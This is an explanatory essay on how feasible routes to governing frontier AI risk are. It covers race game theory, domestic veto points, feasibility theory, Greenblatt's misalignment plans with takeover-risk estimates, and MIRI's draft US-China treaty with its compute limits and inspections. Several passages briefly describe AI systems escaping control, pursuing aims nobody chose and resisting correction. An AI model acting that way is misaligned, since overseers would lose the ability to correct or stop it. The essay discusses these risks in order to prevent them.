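# Governing AI risk when governments cannot agree: which routes are feasible

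## Why governments fail to agree on AI risk

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions that societies use to try to steer how artificial intelligence (AI) is developed and used. Much of it is recent. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and several governments then set up institutes to study AI safety (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Very little of this activity limits what companies may build. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, finds that most efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and considers binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions.

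Those who want more than this fear harm on a very large scale. People could misuse advanced AI, for instance to design biological weapons. Its developers could lose control of it, leaving a system that pursues aims nobody chose and resists correction. Rivalry over AI could also destabilise relations between great powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two sides might both go to war expecting to win. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by over 90 experts, acknowledges continuing disagreement about where the most advanced AI is heading and how large its effects will be.

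### What there is to control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them. Much of the argument about it concerns its path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and then perhaps to superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

Building and using such systems takes compute, or processing power, which is measured in operations or numbers of chips. During training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well on the data and tasks that the developer has chosen. Running the model, called inference, uses those numbers to answer a question or carry out a job. A frontier training run uses a great many chips for weeks or months, while a single copy of the finished model needs far less hardware.

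A rule on training has to cover a small number of very large sites, while anyone with a copy of a trained model would have to be covered by a rule on running it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that a project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, and that outsiders could tell it apart from civilian AI work. They concede this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or train with much less compute.

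Decisive government action on AI risk means binding measures strong enough to stop, slow or redirect frontier AI development. A cap on training compute or a licence that the state can refuse would qualify, but a duty to publish test results would not. The best-known demand for such action is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, issued in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's polling found that 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues observe that most critics call the proposal unfeasible, arguing that if one country stops, another will carry on and win.

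### The race between states

The critics' argument can be stated as a game in which states A and B each choose between restraint (limits on how capable AI may become or how fast it develops) and racing. Each cell below shows A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| **A races** | *T*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (a payoff of 4) to a mutual race (2), and each does worst if it alone holds back. The payoff from racing alone, *T*, is still unspecified.

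Let *T* be 3. If A expects B to show restraint, A does best to do the same, since 4 beats 3. If A expects B to race, A does best to race too, since 2 beats 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither state gains by changing course on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt their companions. The difficulty is assuring each state that the other will show restraint.

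Now let *T* be 5. A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the difficulty here is that each side is tempted to race even if it expects the other to restrain itself.

The remedies differ because information helps only where doubt is the obstacle. In the stag hunt, let *q* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint earns A an average of 4*q* and racing earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better once *q* exceeds two thirds. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, can give A that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A whatever the value of *q*. If an inspector proves that B is complying, A learns only that racing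 will now earn 5. The parties have to change the payoffs by penalizing racing or reducing the prize for winning, and inspection then serves to trigger the penalties.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest over superintelligence is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma), because a race could bring war, loss of control or the end of democratic government even to the winner. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. With those numbers, A should show restraint if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that B will too, so they believe verification could be far from perfect and still work. That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, though. If *T*, the payoff for racing alone, is 3.9 in the table above, the game is still formally a stag hunt, but A needs 95 percent confidence in B's restraint before its own makes sense.

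What, then, decides the size of *T*? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give an explicit condition. Let *A* be the value of developing AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, and *x* the chance (below one half) that a cautious state still wins against a hasty one. Let *c* be the cost that falls on both if either develops AGI hastily, whether through misuse, loss of control or great-power conflict. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

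(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game of the stag-hunt type when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a state gains in expected prize by hurrying while its rival does not. If coming first is worth 10, coming second 2, and the cautious state wins a quarter of the time, that gain is 2, and any shared cost above 2 removes the temptation.

In other models, whether mutual restraint is stable depends on how likely catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the benefit of winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough. A preprint by Roussel and colleagues assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk. For two equally capable states, a winner who takes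 everything and little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The LessWrong model requires a ratio of 5.7 at the same risk. The results differ because the models define a pause differently. In the essay, nobody builds superintelligence, while in the preprint both states continue more slowly and safely, each with an even chance of winning, so they give up less by pausing.

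The model also allows for unequal states, where a comfortable lead does not necessarily make restraint easy. The leader may prefer to pause, while the state behind it may race because it sees a chance to overtake.

We cannot tell from these models which game Washington and Beijing are in, because the answer depends on what their leaders believe about the prize and the danger. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, implies a very large *T*. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but warn that American policy could provoke it into doing so. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this might happen. The United States restricted semiconductor exports to hinder Chinese AI development, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that the controls undermined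 the prospects for cooperation. Such measures may reduce a rival's trust as well as its chance of winning.

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation, because each fears that cheating now will lose it the benefits of cooperating later. This deterrent works badly when governments are competing over AGI, which Abraham and colleagues treat as a one-time event that ends the game. In their model, cooperation becomes harder as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round rises, because there are likely to be fewer later rounds in which to punish cheating.

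### Agreement at home

Everything so far treats a state as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their own model. They note that an American governing party also competes to keep power, on a four-year presidential cycle, and may choose what helps it in the next election over what is good for the country in the long run.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis analyses this kind of obstacle by looking at the people and bodies that must consent to a policy change. Each is a veto point because its refusal alone can block the decision. The more veto points there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer alternatives can replace the existing policy.

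If AI rules are rated from 0 to 10 for strictness and the present rule is a 2, a chamber whose ideal is 6 will accept anything from 2 to 10, because every rule in that range is at least as close to its ideal as the present one. If a second chamber whose ideal is 3 must also agree, the range shrinks to between 2 and 4. If a president whose ideal is 1 must agree too, nothing stricter than 2 can pass, even though both chambers want a stricter rule. Congress has been deadlocked over AI in much the same way.

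In a 1988 article, Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts and also with legislators, parties and interest groups at home, and needs a deal that both groups will accept. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win approval at home the win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap. If the United States could ratify only a treaty with a strictness of 2 to 4, and China only one of 5 to 7, the talks would fail even if both leaders would personally have settled on 5. The United States and China talked about AI in 2026, but a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which in 1999 rejected the nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed in 1996.

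A negotiator with a narrow win-set, the range of agreements the legislature would ratify, can bargain harder by truthfully telling the other side that the legislature will accept nothing more. But if the win-set is too narrow, the two sides cannot reach a deal.

Leaders can sometimes bypass the veto points by acting on their own authority, but their successors can reverse what they do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 US executive order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, a requirement that ended when the administration changed. A foreign government that has watched such a reversal will assign a lower *q* to the next American promise, and a stag hunt that was close to being solved can become a race again.

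### How many have to agree

Not every protective measure needs the consent of every state. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that common goods differ in how individual contributions combine into the total. Economists had usually assumed a simple sum. Hirshleifer added a weakest-link rule, under which the total equals the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it equals the largest. Suppose that three states contribute 9, 6 and 1, and the third then withdraws:

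| What the total depends on | With all three | After the third withdraws | AI measures of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest contributor | 1 | 0 | A global halt to frontier training; keeping a dangerous model from thieves when several states hold it |
| The sum of contributions | 16 | 15 | Repairing vulnerable software; watching for new epidemics |
| The single best effort | 9 | 9 | Discovering how to make AI systems reliable and controllable |

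Hirshleifer notes that under the weakest-link rule, each member has a veto over the total. A global halt therefore faces the same obstacle between states that Tsebelis describes within them. The number of states with such a veto may be small for now. Roberts and colleagues suggest that agreement among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough for the key risks, because so few places can develop advanced AI.

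Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied this kind of analysis to international problems in *Why Cooperate?*, and Grace (2016) extended it to AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*. Barrett puts agreements on mutual restraint, such as the ban on nuclear tests, in their own category and notes that they are hard to enforce. For Grace, that category includes restraint in a government-led race for superintelligence. She treats technical safety research as a best-effort good, like defence against asteroids, which one capable country may well supply for its own sake.

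There are good reasons to expect even rivals to cooperate on research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information, since some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. But research is a best-effort good, and a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* points out that leaders would rather leave the cost of such goods to another country that can afford it.

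A single laboratory can discover a method for keeping AI systems under control, but every developer whose system could cause a catastrophe must use it, which makes adoption another weakest-link problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developing better tools does little by itself to get anyone to adopt them.

Abraham and colleagues treat restraint as a weakest-link good because they assume that one hasty state is enough to bring the whole shared harm on everyone. But they acknowledge that the danger might instead grow with the number of states that race. In that case, each state that slows down reduces the danger somewhat, so restraint is worthwhile even if other states refuse.

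People who want to reduce AI risk have six main routes, which require very different amounts of agreement. The United States and China could accept common limits and verify each other's compliance. A coalition of willing governments could adopt shared rules without waiting for every country. One leading state could act alone, using its power over chips, markets or its own companies. Even a divided national legislature may pass a narrow law, and individual American states can legislate where Congress does not. Companies, auditors, insurers and employees can impose limits that no statute requires. Finally, governments and others can leave frontier development unrestrained and work on resilience, which is society's capacity to prevent, absorb and repair harm from AI systems that already exist.

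## What feasibility means and how it is assessed

A measure's feasibility is how likely it is to be adopted and to last if the relevant actors pursue it. Anyone choosing between the six routes has to weigh feasibility against what a measure would achieve. For example, a treaty between the United States and China might remove far more risk than a law that makes companies report their safety tests, but the reporting law is far easier to pass.

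Feasibility differs from likelihood because it assumes that someone tries. Suppose a bill to license frontier developers has a 60 percent chance of passing if the president campaigns for it and no chance otherwise. If there is a 5 percent chance that he campaigns, the bill's overall chance of passing is 3 percent. Passing it is still quite feasible for the president, and it is unlikely mainly because he probably won't try.

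Feasibility is also separate from desirability, which is whether we should want a measure, and from effectiveness, which is how much risk it would remove once in force. The Future of Life Institute's polling suggests that many Americans find a ban on superintelligence desirable, but it does not show whether two thirds of the Senate would ratify one.

### Hard and soft constraints

The main account of feasibility in political philosophy starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith develop this idea into a yes-or-no test and a test that compares degrees of feasibility.

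An outcome fails the yes-or-no test if a hard constraint rules it out. In a companion article, Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts the laws of logic and nature among these constraints. She adds limits that may lift later, such as the most money and labour a builder could possibly raise for a project. An outcome *O* passes if some agent has an action *A* that gives it any chance at all:

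*P*(*O* | *A*) > 0

Almost every proposal for governing AI passes a test that rules out only the impossible, since no law of nature stops governments from closing data centres. Lawford-Smith therefore thinks politics needs a graded test, which measures feasibility as the probability of the outcome given the best action open to the agent. Soft constraints, including the economic system, political institutions, culture and other people's motivation, lower that probability without reducing it to zero. The US Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties is a soft constraint, because a president can overcome it by winning enough votes.

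Feasibility also depends on what people know. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, points out that space flight was infeasible given the knowledge of the early twentieth century, though the laws of nature permitted it. He adds that if nobody has yet found a vaccine for a disease but finding one seems possible, the wish to eradicate the disease is a reason to pay for research. By the same reasoning, if a limit on AI training is infeasible because inspectors cannot yet check compliance, governments have a reason to develop better means of inspection.

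To be feasible, an outcome must be accessible, meaning that some route leads to it from here, and stable once reached. The 2023 US executive order on AI was accessible, since a president could issue it alone, but it was not stable. How much stability a measure needs depends on how long it has to last. A six-month pause in frontier training may be much more feasible than a thirty-year one.

### Feasible for whom

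On the graded test, the same outcome can be more feasible for one agent than for another. Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving, while Australia can do little to take in people who are not allowed out. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) makes the same point about American health care. Members of Congress and the president can reform it by passing and signing a bill, whereas campaigners must first persuade many voters and politicians.

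The agent can be a group, but only if its members have some way of deciding and acting together. A fruit-pickers' union can bring in a harvest that a crowd of unconnected, mostly unwilling individuals cannot. This weakens the claim that "humanity" could simply stop building dangerous AI. Each country could take steps that would add up to a halt if every other country did the same, just as each could help make the world carbon neutral. But Lawford-Smith does not want to call the climate goal feasible on that basis, because that would ignore the problem of getting countries to act together.

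Her account leaves out the agent's own motivation, because people who could do something but don't want to should not be able to escape the duty by pointing to their reluctance. The political theorist David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that this approach misses the obstacles that keep agents from trying. Silva concedes that legislators who defy their voters, donors and party leaders will probably lose their seats, but considers this irrelevant to what is feasible for them. That is a reasonable way to judge the legislators, but it would be a poor way to plan a campaign, which has to overcome their fear of losing their seats.

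The account can handle the difficulty if we specify whose project we are assessing. For an advocate, a senator's fears count as a soft constraint because they are someone else's motivation. The same goes for political will, the willingness of those in power to accept a measure's downsides. An outside campaigner has to treat a president's lack of will as an obstacle, but the president cannot cite it to show that the measure is infeasible for him.

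### Counting the conditions a plan needs

One way to compare strategies is to list everything that must go right for each. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) provides much of the material for this. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each, including lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon.

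| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI together, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to advanced AI and to control of its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
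| Threat of Sabotage | States hold back AI progress by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The National Project has the longest explicit list of conditions. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, get past any limits in hardware or software, and avoid building systems that escape control. It would also have to turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over other actors and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. If each of these seven conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 21 percent (0.8⁷).

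This arithmetic is useful for testing plans that sound plausible at every step, but it is easy to abuse because the number of conditions depends on how finely the analyst divides the plan. A critic could also find seven conditions in a Halt, which looks simpler than a National Project but requires winning over the relevant governments, tracking the chips, securing existing models and maintaining the arrangement for what Barnett and Scher think could be decades. Some conditions are also harder to meet than others, so a plan with fewer conditions can be less likely to succeed. A plan with two conditions at 30 percent each has only a 9 percent chance, far lower than the plan with seven.

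Multiplying the chances also assumes that the conditions are unrelated. Good security at American laboratories would help both to preserve the country's lead and to keep models from terrorists, so those two conditions will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of meeting both is higher than the product. Having more than one way to meet a condition also raises its chance. If either of two independent methods would be enough, and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the condition has a 75 percent chance of being met.

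Barnett and Scher rate how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about, which is closer to effectiveness than to feasibility. The Halt rates at least as well as every other scenario on all four risks, yet they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. Light-Touch is easy to implement because it resembles the present, but they doubt it can last, since they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. In Lawford-Smith's terms, it is accessible but not stable. The Threat of Sabotage needs little cooperation, but it lasts only while security is strong enough to keep models from terrorists and weak enough for rival states to observe and damage each other's projects.

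Their proposal to build an Off Switch before anyone agrees to use it makes sense if feasibility can change over time. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can take a class and learn it. Similarly, governments that cannot agree on a halt today might build the monitoring and legal powers that would make one possible later, if they come to want it.

### Sorting plans by political will

A different approach is to ask what could be done with each level of political support. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges strategies this way for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The plans differ in lead time, the time developers can spend on safety before a competitor overtakes them.

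| Plan | Where the support comes from | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company willing to spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little backing | Little or none, and limited compute |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan A, developers would have time for extensive research and could increase AI capabilities slowly. Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to make AI systems, perhaps by crude methods, trustworthy enough to take over the work. Under Plan D, the team would try to get as much useful safety research as it could from its available systems and compute. Under Plan E, the main task would be to create political will.

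Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D and 75 percent under Plan E, but he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. This is consistent because the value of working on a plan also depends on how likely its circumstances are and how much the work would improve the outcome. His conclusion gives employees and leaders of AI companies a large role, since they could carry out both plans without a new law.

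The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and in the ranking, political will is a single quantity that lowers risk as it grows. Barnett and Scher's National Project is a reason to doubt this, because it would take a great deal of political will in Washington, yet they rate its danger of loss of control, war and lock-in as high. Greenblatt's Plan B also relies on the US government, but he assumes that the government uses the lead for safety. A government alarmed about AI might do that, or it might race harder. The risk therefore depends on what those in power are willing to do as well as how strongly they feel about AI.

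### Comparing with past cases

Both of these methods take the inside view, which means estimating from the details of a plan. The outside view instead starts from how often similar measures have succeeded. Jewell and Cherp use this distinction in research on climate policy. An analyst taking the inside view of a proposed AI treaty would study its clauses, its supporters and the rivalry it has to overcome, while one taking the outside view would begin with the record of earlier treaties and adjust from there.

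That record is poor. In 2022 Hoffman and colleagues published a synthesis of treaty evaluations in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to a summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, the synthesis found that treaties have often fallen short of their intended outcomes, except in international trade and finance. Those that did have an effect worked more by changing norms and expectations than through long-term legal processes. Enforcement was the main feature negotiators could adjust to make a treaty more effective.

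An agreement on frontier AI would mainly concern security, so it belongs with the treaties that have done less well. But the synthesis covers only treaties that states had already adopted, so it does not show how likely they are to adopt a new one. Penalties make compliance more likely, but they may also make governments less willing to sign, because governments hesitate to accept penalties they might one day face themselves.

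The World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad, which is voluntary and carries no penalties, illustrates the opposite problem. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the code's impact in four high-income countries. Four years after the code was adopted, most of the people interviewed knew of no significant change in policy or regulation that had directly resulted from it. To explain this, the paper draws on three conditions that Hoffman and Røttingen set out in 2015 for treaties with social aims. Such a treaty should serve the interests of those who must act on it, have institutions that reward compliance or penalize breaches, and have well-resourced supporters who press for it to be carried out.

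The outside view depends heavily on which past cases one picks, and people in AI governance often pick nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same history can support opposite conclusions about feasibility. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, two decades later, was a relative success. One of the reviewed works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. An analyst using either case should therefore ask whether the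 United States and China are now in a similar position.

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison informative. If inspections of nuclear material succeed because it is physical, that is a reason to expect trouble inspecting software and to look at controls on chips instead. A precedent therefore need only resemble AI in the respect at issue. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite intense security, so it is a useful case for judging how long a secret programme can stay ahead, even if it is little help in deciding how to regulate companies.

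Precedents remain weak evidence when there are so few. Hatz reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn that the early nuclear period is a single case and that the historical record may be biased, and by Ord, who notes that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Hatz adds that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant analogy may shift before researchers finish studying it.

The outside view is also biased against anything new. Lawford-Smith observes that people a few hundred years ago could have asked whether the emancipation of slaves was feasible, and that we know the answer only because it happened. Judging from precedent alone, many of them would have answered no. Measures that nobody has seriously tried have no successes on record, and people using the outside view can easily mistake the lack of attempts for evidence of failure.

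### Asking experts

Surveys and forecasts can draw on knowledge that no list of conditions or precedents contains, provided the question specifies who is assumed to be trying. "Will Congress pass a licensing law by 2030?" is a question about likelihood. A question about feasibility would be how likely the law is to pass if, say, the president and the leaders of both chambers make it a priority. In the invented example at the start of this section, a perfectly informed expert would answer 3 percent to the first kind of question and 60 percent to the second.

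Forecasters can build a track record on unconditional questions, because eventually the event happens or the deadline passes. But an estimate that a law has a 60 percent chance of passing if the president campaigns for it can't be checked if the president never does. This makes it hard to tell which experts to trust on feasibility. Averaging experts' estimates can also mislead. If half of a panel gives a treaty a 1 percent chance and the other half gives it 40 percent, the average is about 20 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. The reasons for their disagreement would be more useful than the average.

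### A worked comparison

Estimates of feasibility become useful when we combine them with estimates of effectiveness. One simple way is to multiply the chance of adoption, the chance of compliance after adoption, and the share of the total risk that the measure would remove if everyone complied. The following comparison uses invented numbers.

| Measure | Adoption | Compliance | Risk removed | Expected reduction |
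|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0210 |
| Reporting law | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0144 |
| Treaty, with a lower chance of adoption | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0126 |

The treaty ranks above the reporting law if its chance of adoption is higher than about 3.4 percent. At 5 percent, it ranks higher even though it will almost certainly fail. None of the methods above is precise enough to tell 3 percent from 5, so people who agree about nearly everything can reach opposite conclusions about which measure to support. Dismissing the treaty merely because it is unlikely to be adopted would also be a mistake. Lawford-Smith argues that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

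An advocate, however, has to decide where to put additional effort, and the totals in the table do not settle that. The reporting law may pass without any help. What matters is how far the effort would move each number. Suppose that a campaign could achieve one of the following:

| Result of the campaign | Added risk reduction |
|---|---|
| The treaty's chance of adoption rises from 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.0042 |
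| Better verification raises the treaty's chance of compliance from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.0060 |
| The law's chance of adoption rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.0008 |
| Stronger provisions raise the share of risk the law removes from 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.0072 |

Here, strengthening the law is the best use of effort, even though the treaty has the higher total. Lobbying for the law achieves least, because it is already likely to pass. But raising one number can lower another. If the stronger provisions drive away enough supporters to push the law's chance of adoption below 0.6, the advocate would have done better to leave the law unchanged. Raising the treaty's chance of compliance to 0.9 through tougher enforcement does more harm than good if its chance of adoption falls below about 0.039.

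Feasibility also depends on who is acting. A foreign minister may be able to raise a treaty's chances by several percentage points, while an engineer at an AI company probably cannot raise them at all. Few organisations can pursue every promising measure at once. Hamlin stresses that actions that are each feasible alone may not be feasible together, and Silva suggests assessing each goal separately before asking which combination an agent has the resources to pursue. A small group might find both the treaty campaign and the law campaign feasible but have enough staff for only one.

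### When a verdict of infeasibility changes the outcome

People's opinions about whether a plan is feasible can change how feasible it is. Other people's motivation is a soft constraint, so a plan becomes less feasible when potential supporters hear that it is hopeless and turn to something else. For example, legislators have little reason to spend time on a bill their colleagues regard as dead, and if it then fails, those who predicted its failure seem to have been right.

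The stag hunt in the previous section, where state A needed more than two-thirds confidence in B's restraint, shows how this could happen between states. At 70 percent confidence, restraint earns A an average of 2.8 and racing 2.7. Suppose A's advisers persuade its leaders that an agreement is infeasible, and the leaders' confidence in B's restraint falls to 60 percent. Restraint now earns 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races, and B has good reason to follow even if it was ready to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same advice would not change A's choice, because A would race anyway.

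Promoting a doubtful plan can draw money and attention away from measures that would have worked. Still, bold proposals sometimes widen the range of options governments are willing to discuss. Hatz credits the early plans for international control of atomic energy with widening the options discussed for AI governance today, although one of them, the Baruch Plan, failed.

Calling a plan infeasible can help make it so, but a critic can reduce that risk by saying for whom the plan is infeasible, by when, and what stands in the way. For example, a critic who says the present Senate would not ratify an AI treaty identifies an obstacle that elections, persuasion or a different draft might remove. Lawford-Smith recommends looking for ways to weaken soft constraints gradually, though with AI, waiting can also eliminate options that are available now.

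## A verified agreement between the United States and China

The most demanding of the six routes is a binding deal in which the United States and China limit frontier AI, inspect each other's data centres and press every other country to comply. Its supporters believe that nothing weaker would prevent a catastrophe and that the two governments could carry it out.

Two groups have worked out what such a deal would contain. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work, released a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario by a team of forecasters under Daniel Kokotajlo. It recommends Plan A, in which the two countries slow down together and reach superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.

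### The argument for a deal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present MIRI's draft and make the fullest case for it. The argument has six premises:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods carries an unacceptable chance of human extinction.
2. Every country would suffer the harm, whoever built the system.
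3. No country can prevent it by stopping alone. An American pause might buy six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.
4. Together, the two can bring in the rest of the world or hold it back. They have most of the frontier developers, and the chip supply runs through a few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the circuits.
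5. Each can check on the other, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips.
6. Once leaders on both sides understand the danger, they will prefer a mutual halt to a race.

Premises 1 to 3 are the case that only a deal is adequate, and premises 4 to 6 that it is achievable.

Readers can accept the first premise without sharing MIRI's much gloomier view. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

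The third premise matters only if a lead of a few months is too short to make AI safe. Under Greenblatt's Plan C, a company would use that lead to hand safety research over to AI systems. If that worked, nobody would need a treaty. Scher and colleagues call the plan an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and systems capable enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Someone more confident in Plan C could still want a treaty, but as the safest of several options.

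The sixth premise is a forecast about people, and there is little evidence for it. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that other states may join later. The Council acts only by consensus. A technical body does the day-to-day work and can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

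The first set of rules limits training by the total number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| Further training, above 10²³, of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time, took about three times that many to train. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models and restricts only how much they can retrain them. MIRI would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits training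 compute instead.

Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on an undeclared cluster of that size would be possible but impractically slow. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

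The research limits are more controversial. They cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the compute limits would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the same result takes one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years, so a single H100 can do more than 16 could before. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance with the ban, the two governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that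 the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 research staff.

A member that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected member must then open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so under the current draft China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would then rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft forbids the other to obstruct.

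If members discover a violation, they start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member may take them on credible evidence, and the others promise not to treat them as aggression. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China, both nuclear powers, relying on that promise.

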